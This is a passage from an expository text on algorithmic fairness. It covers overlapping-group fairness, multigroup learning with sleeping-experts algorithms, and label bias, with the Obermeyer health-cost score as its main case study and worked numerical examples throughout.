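Overlap also causes trouble for balance-based fairness. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A rule approves only Black men and white women:

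| Approval rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, yet it approves no Black women. If half the people in each combination of race and sex would repay a loan, it also satisfies equal opportunity for both. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found similar disparities when they applied standard training methods to real data.

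Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to require balance across a very large collection of subgroups. They proved that finding a violation in such a collection can be as hard as weak agnostic learning, which also makes it hard to find badly calibrated subgroups. In practice, simple approximate methods worked fairly well. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the researchers trained rules that had approximately equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted combination of 18 attributes could define and still made useful predictions.

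The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, because any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Rothblum and Yona add that as the collection grows, a decision maker may be able to achieve balance only by making trivial predictions or by deliberately making worse predictions for some groups.

To see why, suppose the collection includes a group for every combination of the facts that a bank records. Unless the bank uses a lottery, it approves either everyone or no one in each group, because their records are identical. Demographic parity then forces it to approve all applicants or none. With a lottery, it would have to give every applicant the same chance of approval. Requiring equal false positive rates has the same effect across all groups that include someone who would default. Under either requirement, the bank has to ignore almost everything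 it knows about its applicants.

One rule can satisfy performance-based fairness for a larger collection of groups. If the bank knew each applicant's true chance of repaying, it could make the best decision for each person, and therefore for every group that person belongs to. But this assumes that the same decision is best for all of those groups.

### Two groups that no single rule can satisfy

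Blum and Lykouris constructed a case in which no single rule is best for both groups. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20 people belong to both. Everyone who is only in A has the outcome, and nobody who is only in B has it. Half of the 20 shared members have it, but nothing in their records shows which half. The goal for each group is to minimize the average of its false positive and false negative rates.

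- The best rule for A flags the 80 people who are only in A and none of the shared members. It misses 10 of the 90 people in A with the outcome and has no false positives. The average is ½ × 1/9 = 1/18, or 5.6%.
- The best rule for B flags the shared members and nobody else in B. It wrongly flags 10 of the 90 people in B without the outcome and misses nobody. The average is again 1/18.

A single rule can be right about everyone outside the overlap, but it has to make one decision about each shared member. If it flags each of them with probability p, the averages are:

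A: ½ × [p + (1 − p)/9] = (1 + 8p)/18

B: ½ × [(1 − p) + p/9] = (9 − 8p)/18

| Chance of flagging a shared member | Average of the two error rates in A | Average of the two error rates in B | Plain errors in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | 5.6% | 10% |

The averages for A and B always add up to 10/18, so at least one of them is 5/18 (about 0.28) or more. That is five times what the group could achieve with its own rule. More data or computing power would not help, because the rule is already chosen with full knowledge of the population. Blum and Lykouris show that the conflict remains if each group instead minimizes the larger of its two error rates, or any fixed weighted average that gives weight to both.

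The conflict disappears if both groups simply count errors. Any rule gets about half of the shared members wrong, which is 10 mistakes per 100 people in each group, and neither group's own rule does better.

The two measures differ in how much a mistake counts against each group. Only 10 people in A lack the outcome, so wrongly flagging one of them raises A's average by 5 percentage points. Missing one of the 90 people who have the outcome raises it by only 0.56 points. In B these amounts are reversed. When the measure is plain errors, each mistake about a shared member counts equally against both groups.

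A hospital can still treat some mistakes as worse than others. If a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms in both groups, then flagging all the shared members is better for both, since it leads to 10 false alarms instead of 10 missed cases. One rule may no longer serve both groups when the weight given to a mistake depends on who else is in the group.

### Measures of error that groups can share

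Rothblum and Yona worked out which measures of error avoid this conflict. They call a measure compatible if, for any groups and any benchmark rules, some predictor does about as well for each group as that group's best rule. They assume that the measure always has a single best prediction for one person with a known probability of the outcome. A measure is then compatible exactly when the best prediction for a person depends only on that person's features and probability, not on the rest of the group.

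Plain error meets the condition, because it is best to flag anyone whose probability is at least 50%. Squared error meets it too, because the best score is the person's true probability. The average of the false positive and false negative rates does not. Let q be a person's probability of having the outcome and b the group's base rate. Leaving the person unflagged raises the false negative rate in proportion to q/b, and flagging them raises the false positive rate in proportion to (1 − q)/(1 − b). Flagging is better when

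q/b > (1 − q)/(1 − b), or equivalently q > b

The base rate is 90% in group A and 10% in group B. A person in both groups with a probability of 50% is below A's threshold and above B's.

Part of the proof uses a collection of groups that contains the whole population and each person as a group of one. If the best predictions for the population differ from the best predictions for each person alone, no predictor can be best for all these groups. Conversely, if the best prediction depends only on the person, a predictor that uses the true probabilities is best for every group.

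True probabilities are calibrated in every group, so one rule can also be calibrated across overlapping groups, which makes multicalibration possible. This holds even though calibration can't be measured one person at a time.

When a measure combines accuracy with similar treatment of similar people, one rule may not serve every group. Suppose that people who belong only to group S never have the outcome, people who belong to both S and T always have it, and the measure treats these two kinds of people as similar. The best rule for T then flags the shared members. If similarity carries enough weight, the best rule for S treats all its members alike and flags nobody.

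If we only count mistakes, one predictor can serve overlapping groups well. Suppose A's best rule makes three mistakes on the people in both groups and B's makes five. Using A's rule for those people leaves A's result unchanged and gives B two fewer mistakes. Choosing the rule with fewer mistakes for each combination of groups produces a predictor that is at least as good for every group as its own best rule.

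This predictor usually is not one of the benchmark rules, as Tosh and Hsu (2021) point out in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. An example in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has only two benchmark rules, which flag everyone or no one. With 60 people in each part of the population, the numbers are:

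| | Only in the first group | In both groups | Only in the second group | Mistakes in the first group | Mistakes in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 30 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 0 of 60 | | |
| Flag everyone | 30 wrong | 20 wrong | 60 wrong | 50 | 80 |
| Flag no one | 30 wrong | 40 wrong | 0 wrong | 70 | 40 |
| Flag only the first group | 30 wrong | 20 wrong | 0 wrong | 50 | 20 |

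Neither benchmark rule is best for both groups, but flagging only the first group matches the best result for that group and halves the mistakes in the second. The remaining problem is finding such a predictor when many combinations contain too few people to show which rule is better.

### Combining rules with sleeping experts

The method that Blum and Lykouris use learns as people arrive one at a time, and it does not assume that future applicants will resemble past ones. They measure its success by regret, which is how much more error a group suffers than it would have under its best benchmark rule:

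regret of group g = (expected mistakes on members of g) − (mistakes that the best benchmark rule for g would have made on them)

If a lender makes 130 mistakes on 1,000 women and the best rule would have made 100, the regret for women is 30 mistakes, or 3 per 100 women. The lender cannot know the best rule in advance, because it is the one that turns out to make the fewest mistakes.

Blum and Lykouris noticed that computer scientists had solved a similar problem in the 1990s with "sleeping experts." In that setting, an expert is a rule that makes predictions on some occasions and abstains, or sleeps, on others. The lender makes a copy of each benchmark rule for each group, and the copy is awake only when a member of that group applies. Another set of copies is awake for everyone, which protects the lender's overall accuracy. For each applicant, the algorithm does the following:

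1. It finds the copies that are awake.
2. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their weights, and follows its prediction.
3. When the outcome is known, it raises the weights of awake copies that did better than its own expected result and lowers the weights of those that did worse. The other weights stay the same.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* uses a simple formula for the last step, in which η is a small number that sets the speed of learning:

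new weight = old weight × [1 + η × (algorithm's expected loss − copy's loss)]

Suppose an immigrant woman applies, and three copies are awake: a general rule with weight 0.10, a rule for women with 0.06 and a rule for immigrants with 0.04. The algorithm follows them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If only the women's rule is right, the expected loss is 0.7. With η = 0.1, the weight of the women's rule rises by 7% to 0.0642, and the other two fall by 3% to 0.097 and 0.0388. The three weights still add up to 0.20.

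This constant total limits the regret. If there are N copies, each starts with a weight of 1/N, and none can ever exceed 1. A copy that keeps beating the algorithm on the T(g) members of its group ends with a weight of at least

(1/N) × exp(η × regret − η² × T(g))

Since this is at most 1, the regret is at most (log N)/η + η × T(g), where log is the natural logarithm. The best choice of η makes this bound 2 × √(T(g) × log N). With 1,000 copies and a group of 10,000 people, the regret is at most 526 mistakes, or about 5 per 100 members.

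Larger groups need a smaller η, so one value cannot be ideal for all of them. Blum and Lykouris therefore use AdaNormalHedge, an algorithm that adjusts itself for each copy. Its regret is on the order of √(T(g) × log N) for every group at once. The average regret per member shrinks toward zero as a group grows, and adding groups increases it only slightly because N appears only inside a logarithm. The lender can also add a rule later, for instance when an outside organization notices that a group is getting poor predictions. The algorithm then treats the new rule as if it had been asleep until then.

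### Learning only from approved applicants

The algorithm needs data on whether each prediction was right, but a bank or college gets this only for the people it accepts. If it wrongly rejects almost everyone in a group, it will collect little evidence of its mistake.

A bank can learn about the people it would refuse only by approving some of them as an experiment. Blum and Lykouris study a stricter version of the problem, in which finding out any person's outcome counts as one mistake. Guarantees for this version also hold for the bank.

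Suppose the bank checks T^a of its T applicants, where a is between 0 and 1. The regret on the checked applicants is about the square root of their number, T^(a/2). Each checked applicant represents T^(1 − a) applicants, so the total regret is about T^(1 − a/2). The checks add another T^a. Setting a = 2/3 minimizes the larger of these two amounts and makes both T^(2/3). With a million applicants, the bank would check 10,000 and have a regret of about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 if it saw every outcome without checking.

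That is the best any method can guarantee in this setting, even for a single group. Blum and Lykouris give three methods for overlapping groups, but none quite achieves it. The table leaves out constants and a factor of √(log N). The last column applies each bound to a group of 10,000 people among a million applicants, with k = 10 groups.

| Whom the bank checks | Bound on the group's regret | Main weakness | Example |
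|---|---|---|---|
| Random people within each combination of groups | 2^(k/3) × T(g)^(2/3) | Grows exponentially with the number of groups | 4,700 |
| One random person in every block of T^(1/3) applicants | T^(1/6) × T(g)^(1/2) | Depends on the total number of applicants | 1,000 |
| Random members of each group, in blocks that end once some group g has had T(g)^(1/4) members | k × T(g)^(3/4) | Grows faster with the size of the group | 10,000 |

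If the bank saw every outcome, the figure in the last column would be 100. A bound of 10,000 guarantees nothing, since the group has only 10,000 members. With fixed blocks, a group of fewer than 100 of the million applicants would also have no meaningful guarantee. These bounds cover the worst case, so a real bank might do much better. Blum and Lykouris left open whether some method could reach T(g)^(2/3) for every group without handling each combination separately.

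Checking people can also harm them. A person who gets a loan only because the bank wants to learn from it may default and damage their credit record, while the better predictions mostly benefit later applicants.

### Why a group might stay, and why it might hide a rule

The regret bound gives groups a reason to stay with a shared lender, because a large group can gain very little per member by leaving to start its own, even if many of its members also belong to other groups.

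The group must also decide whether to tell the lender about every rule it knows. Blum and Lykouris show that it can do better by keeping one secret. In their example, group B is the whole population and group S is half of it. The average losses are:

| Rule | Members of S | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | 1 | 0 |
| S's own rule | 0.2 | Asleep |
| B's own rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If B withholds its rule, the algorithm soon learns to use S's rule for members of S. Only the general rule applies to everyone else, and it makes no mistakes on them. The average loss in B is therefore (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1.

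If B reveals its rule, the algorithm gives the general rule a very low weight because it performed so badly in S. The algorithm then uses B's rule at least half the time for people outside S, where the general rule would have been perfect. The average loss in B rises to at least (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. The regret guarantee still holds, because the best single rule for B is B's own, which has an average loss of 0.2.

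A decent new rule can therefore make predictions worse for the population as a whole. The harm would be the same even if researchers contributed B's rule in good faith.

The algorithm goes wrong because it keeps one weight for the general rule across the whole population. With separate weights for each combination of groups, the general rule would keep a high weight outside S. Blum and Lykouris prove that no group could then gain much by hiding a rule, but each new group can double the number of combinations. Blum and Lykouris leave open whether a fast algorithm could remove the incentive to hide rules while keeping the regret guarantee.

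### How much data a shared predictor needs

Many banks and hospitals train a predictor on past records instead of learning as people arrive. Tosh and Hsu showed that sleeping experts can help here too. The software goes through the records one at a time, as if the people were arriving, and then averages the predictors it used along the way. If a group has n records, its excess error over its best benchmark rule is about

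√(log(number of rules × number of groups) / n)

An earlier method by Rothblum and Yona covered more measures of error but needed far more data. Tosh and Hsu calculate that halving the excess error would take about 256 times as many records with that method, compared with four times as many with their own.

The formula is useless if the number of groups or rules is infinite, as when a hospital considers every group that some range of ages and blood pressures can define. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* handles this case by measuring how flexible the two collections are. Its measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom a collection can split in every possible way. If the dimensions are d_G for the groups and d_H for the rules, the number of records needed is about

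(d_G + d_H) / ε²

Here ε is the allowed excess error, weighted by each group's share of the population. The paper proves that this many records are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that under mild conditions no method can succeed with substantially fewer, even with unlimited computing power. A more flexible collection of groups therefore requires more data.

The method that achieves this bound repeatedly searches for a group and a rule together. Even when the best group and the best rule are each easy to find alone, finding the best pair can be NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless P = NP. If each person belongs to only a few groups and a hospital can list those groups, ordinary training on one group at a time is enough.

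Ardeshir and colleagues show that learning can be faster when every group has a benchmark rule that makes no mistakes on it, though different groups may need different rules. A group's error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, even with infinitely many groups of limited flexibility. The most direct way to find a predictor that achieves this is also NP-hard, but with a moderate number of groups, a developer can train one rule for each group and combine the results.

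Few groups in medicine or lending have a perfect rule, but Sun and colleagues show that a predictor can still learn at the faster rate under weaker conditions. One is that the benchmark set contains the best possible rule for the group and every member's probability of the outcome is at least a fixed distance from 50%. Another is that the group's best rule beats every rival by at least a fixed amount in each combination of memberships within the group. A sleeping-experts predictor with a suitable way of updating its weights learns faster on the groups that meet such a condition and at the usual rate on the others, even if no one specifies in advance which groups those are.

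Sun and colleagues prove that the slower rate can be unavoidable even when the best rule clearly outperforms the others on average across the group and some further conditions hold. A rule can do much better than the others in a group as a whole but not among the members who also belong to another group.

Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, measure what a group loses by sharing a predictor. They compare the group's error under the shared predictor with its error under a predictor that has to serve only that group. The two errors can be equal if the groups do not overlap. If they do overlap, the ratio of the first error to the second grows very slowly with the sample size and does not depend on the number of groups, provided that every group has a perfect rule and the data are a random sample.

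The loss can be much larger if the people are not a random sample. In one version of the problem, the predictor is given everyone's features and all but one of their outcomes, and it has to predict the missing outcome, which is chosen at random. With k groups, the error for some group can be (k − 1)/2 times what it would be if that group were considered alone, as long as there are at least k(k − 1)/2 people. With 45 groups and 1,000 people, that error can be 22 times as large. Bergam and colleagues constructed the data to make the loss large, so it would probably be much smaller in practice. Still, a hospital should not assume that a guarantee for random samples applies to patients selected in some other way.

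### What the bounds mean for small groups

All these guarantees are weaker for small groups. The table shows Tosh and Hsu's bound for 1,000 rules and 1,000 groups, along with the faster rate. It leaves out constants, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

| Records from the group | Excess error at the usual rate | Excess error at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 percentage points | 14 percentage points |
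| 1,000 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.014 |

For a group with only 28 records, such as American Indian or Alaska Native patients at the Boston children's hospital, the bound at the usual rate is about 70 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing.

A guarantee that weights errors by each group's share of the population can hide large errors in small groups. Suppose a hospital limits each group's weighted excess error to 1%. A group that makes up 0.5% of patients cannot exceed that limit, even if the predictor is wrong about everyone in the group. To protect a group with share γ, the hospital has to set the limit at γ times the excess error it would accept within the group.

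This can require a great deal of data. Suppose the group makes up 1% of patients and the hospital will accept an excess error of 2 percentage points within it. According to *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, the number of records needed is proportional to:

- 1/(γ² × ε²) = 25 million with the paper's general method
- 1/(γ × ε²) = 250,000 if each patient belongs to only a few groups that the hospital can list
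- 1/(γ × ε) = 5,000 if, in addition, every group has a perfect benchmark rule

The hospital would have to multiply these figures by a factor that reflects how flexible the groups and rules are. The first figure is high partly because of the method, and the paper leaves open whether a fast general method could come close to the second.

Most of the uncertainty for a small group comes from having so few records, so giving the group its own predictor would not solve the problem. With 1,000 rules, Tosh and Hsu's bound for a predictor shared by 1,000 groups is only about 1.4 times the bound for one group alone. Cutting the number of rules from 1,000 to 10 would lower the shared predictor's bound by only 18% and might remove the rule that the group needs. Collecting four times as many records from the group would halve the bound.

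## A hospital care program: accurate predictions of the wrong thing

More records make a predictor better at predicting the outcome in those records. That outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters, as when a court uses new arrests to measure new crimes. If the stand-in understates the real outcome in one group, a score can predict the stand-in accurately for every group and still treat that group badly. Researchers call this label bias, after the machine learning term for a recorded outcome. The best-known case is a score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

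### The program and its score

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied high-risk care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems rely on commercial scores to decide whom to enroll. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

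The researchers obtained a widely used score for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

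| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. They also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anemia, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

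Both findings can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include poor transportation, difficulty getting away from work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

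Suppose that a health system spends k dollars per illness in a group, and that a score s predicts costs accurately. The average number of illnesses among people with that score is then

s ÷ k

Patients with a score of $24,000 have four illnesses on average if spending is $6,000 per illness, and five if it is $4,800. More accurate cost predictions cannot remove this difference.

A performance-based guarantee therefore covers only the recorded outcome. A hospital could make the cost score multicalibrated, or reduce its regret to zero for every group, and Black patients would still need to be sicker than white patients to qualify. Adding race to the model, which improved predictions of college grades, could make this worse, because the model could learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients and lower their scores further.

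*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) defends the use of race in medical scores but accepts this point. The paper quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others, who found that choosing the wrong target to predict was "far more common" than choosing the right one but predicting it inaccurately for some groups. They advise developers to worry more about the target than about which variables predict it.

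### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated selecting patients by illness. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no hospital can know in advance. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of information, each to predict a different outcome. In the table, "avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The last three columns show how much of each total came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

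| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic illnesses instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new model was worse at identifying expensive patients, which could matter to an insurer that mainly wants to save money. But care programs work largely by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and the patients selected by the illness model accounted for almost as much of the cost of those crises as the patients selected by the total-cost model.

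The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same data and training process but predicted an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the problem.

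Doctors' judgment made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses among those with similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

Illness is an imperfect target too. The program is based on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which may not be true. A count of diagnosed illnesses can also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients.

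### Which check would have caught the fault

A check for demographic parity would have wrongly suggested that the score favored Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the enrollment threshold, so about 4.5% of Black patients were above it, compared with 2.8% of white patients. Enforcing parity would have cut Black patients' share of the places by about a third.

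Checking error rates helps only if the hospital measures them against illness. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 white patients, 100 of them seriously ill, and 1,000 Black patients, 160 of them seriously ill. In each group, 80 of the sick patients receive expensive treatment, and nobody else has high costs. A perfect cost predictor flags those 80 people in each group.

| Check | White patients | Black patients |
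|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among everyone | 80 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |
| Flagged, among those with high costs | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Flagged, among those without high costs | 0 of 920 | 0 of 920 |
| Flagged, among the seriously ill | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Seriously ill, among those not flagged | 20 of 920 (2%) | 80 of 920 (9%) |

The predictor satisfies demographic parity, and when checked against cost it also satisfies equalized odds and calibration within groups. When checked against illness, it violates equal opportunity, and a low score indicates a different chance of illness in each group. The hospital can therefore detect the fault with either family of fairness requirements, but only if it checks the predictions against illness rather than cost.

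The mistake was to treat the use of care as the need for it, and ordinary checks on the quality of a measurement might not have caught this either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

### When the records say less about one group

Even with the right target, the available information may predict it poorly for one group. The three-part split that Chen and colleagues use applies to each group's error:

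error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the part of the outcome that can't be predicted from the recorded information. Bias, in this technical sense, comes from using a type of model that fits the group badly, and variance comes from learning from a limited sample.

Two groups can have the same error for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 6% error for the majority and a 10% error for a minority with 400 records. The hospital has too few records if the minority's error follows the first formula below, while the records leave out something important if it follows the second.

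- 5% + 100%/√n gives 10% with 400 records and 6% with 10,000.
- 9% + 20%/√n gives 10% with 400 records and 9.2% with 10,000.

More records would close the gap in the first case but hardly change it in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on samples of increasing size and fitting a curve of this kind to each group's errors. A hospital can then estimate the effect of more data before paying for it.

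One model used words from the first 48 hours of notes on 25,879 adult intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in the hospital. Its error rates differed between ethnic groups, and group size did not explain the pattern. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates.

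More training data reduced the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps, but the errors seemed to be leveling off above zero. The researchers then sorted the notes by topic to find where the gaps were largest. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A hospital could start by recording more information about cancer patients or collecting more of their records, instead of gathering data on everyone.

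In another experiment, on book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors than for male authors. The researchers estimated that more reviews of books by women might eliminate the gap.

As with thin credit files, Blum and Lykouris's witness test cannot detect a difference in noise, and equalizing the errors would not supply the missing information. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a developer can equalize errors only by adding information or by accepting more bias or variance than the best possible rule has. The second option can mean leveling down.

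Their method also treats the recorded outcome as correct. A score that predicts cost could have no bias or variance, and equal noise in both groups, but still understate Black patients' need for care.

### Who chooses the benchmark rules

A group's regret also depends on which rules the decision maker includes in the comparison, and removing a rule can never increase it. Suppose a hospital's score is wrong for 30% of Black patients, while a rule based on diagnoses is wrong for 26% and a rule based on laboratory results is wrong for 20%. If the benchmark set includes both alternatives, the regret is 10 percentage points. Without the laboratory rule it is 4 points, and without either alternative it is zero, so the hospital can appear to have solved the problem without changing its predictions.

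This is the kind of manipulation that Rothblum and Yona warn about, along with deleting the information that identifies a group.

A benchmark set can also be poor unintentionally. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health risk scores, including the one they studied, it judged accuracy by how well the scores predicted costs. A health system that chose the most accurate score would have had a good cost predictor by industry standards, but it would have learned nothing about need from the comparison.

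An outside reviewer should therefore ask for each group's actual error as well as its regret, and for a list of the data and rules the hospital left out. Letting outsiders propose rules, as in a bias bounty, makes it harder to leave out a good one. But if the contest scores entries on costs, it will reward better predictions of costs.

### Whether parity can repair a faulty outcome

Supporters of accurate prediction can accept all of this and reply that the remedy is a better target or better data. Sharad Goel, who has researched risk scores in criminal justice, gives this reply in a talk abstract in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*. Goel argues that developers must define and measure their targets carefully, and that popular mathematical definitions of fairness are generally no substitute for doing so.

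An example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) supports the reply. A model that learns from doctors' diagnoses of diabetes will underestimate the risk for people who see doctors less often, even if it predicts diagnoses accurately. The paper describes a dataset in which everyone had a blood test, so researchers could use the results to fill in the missing diagnoses.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 160 of them in the first group and only 100 in the second. A rule that flags 80% of the diagnosed people in each group satisfies equal opportunity according to the records. If it flags nobody else, it finds 128 of the 200 people with diabetes in the first group (64%) but only 80 of the 200 in the second (40%), because doctors missed more cases in the second group.

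Kusner and Loftus make the same point about loans in an essay in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers refuse to hire disabled people, some disabled borrowers will fail to repay loans they could have repaid with a job. Equal opportunity protects only people who repay, so it does not address this injustice.

Demographic parity can help when the recorded outcome is biased, because it does not use that outcome. In the diabetes example, flagging equal numbers of people in each group would be an improvement, because the true rates are equal. *How to be fair?* (2024) develops this argument mathematically. If a fair world would satisfy parity, and the data do not because the labels are biased, then the most accurate model for that world also satisfies parity. The paper derives a test of whether a dataset could have arisen this way.

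It is hard to know what the fair world looks like. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2, so equal enrollment rates would have left the sicker group with too few places. An earlier method, in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), treats labels as unbiased if they satisfy a chosen constraint, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, so it can correct the labels only if someone has chosen the right constraint.

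Researchers who know how the errors arise can model them directly. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes a statistical model that links the recorded outcome to the true one. If a small study with blood tests showed that doctors miss half of the diabetes cases in a group, researchers could use the model to raise the estimates for that group. This adjustment is based on evidence about the errors rather than an assumption that the groups should have equal rates.

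### Finding and correcting biased labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that even mild label bias can undo the benefit of collecting more data. In its experiments, even a small share of wrong labels for a disadvantaged group could widen the gap in true positive rates. With relatively weak label bias, the group could be better off if the developer left its members out of the training data entirely. A hospital should therefore check its labels before it spends money on more records.

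In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a check called AEquity that needs only a small sample. It measures how hard it is for a simple neural network to learn the patterns in each group's data. If Black and white patients labeled high-risk differ greatly on this measure, the label may not mean the same thing for both groups.

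The researchers applied AEquity to Obermeyer and colleagues' problem with 1,024 patients, half of them Black. The two groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale when total costs defined who was high-risk, but the difference was not statistically significant when active chronic illnesses were used instead. Models predicted every target about equally well for both races, so comparing accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

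AEquity could help a hospital choose among several prediction targets early in a project, but it cannot show that any of them is right. A model can learn equally easily from two groups' data even if the label misses what matters in both. When the target was chronic illnesses, some difference between groups remained among lower-risk patients, and the method cannot identify the exact cause of a difference.

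Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried to correct the bias by choosing features. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points.

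They first trained ordinary models on numerical summaries of the application texts produced by an OpenAI language model. These summaries revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly, although the researchers had left gender out as a separate feature. The researchers then rewrote each application with male or female names, pronouns and similar details. On average, the male version's predicted score exceeded the female version's by about

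−0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The first number is the difference with unbiased labels, which slightly favored women. The rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91. With b = 1, the male version gains about 1.2 points. With b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants.

Removing names and pronouns did not fully hide gender, because a model could still often distinguish men from women. Removing all information about gender from the summaries pushes admissions toward demographic parity, which can penalize the better-qualified group. In the experiment, this method selected a class with lower true scores than the researchers' own method did.

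Their method replaces the summaries with 396 features that admissions officers consider relevant, such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model rates each application on these features. Models trained on the ratings showed almost no bias between the male and female versions and selected the strongest and most gender-balanced classes, even when the labels were heavily biased.

The new models predicted the true scores more accurately than the ordinary ones, even though they were less accurate at predicting the biased labels. A college that compared the models only on its recorded decisions would have chosen the wrong one. Isley and colleagues build on a finding from *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) that when labels are biased, extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse.

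The correction works best when the bias depends on something irrelevant to the decision, because the developer can leave it out of the model. In another simulation, the researchers gave extra points to applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Undergraduate major was one of the relevant features, so the new models learned the bias, and the quality of the selected class fell as the bonus grew. To correct that kind of bias, the college would need a better measure of which applicants do well.
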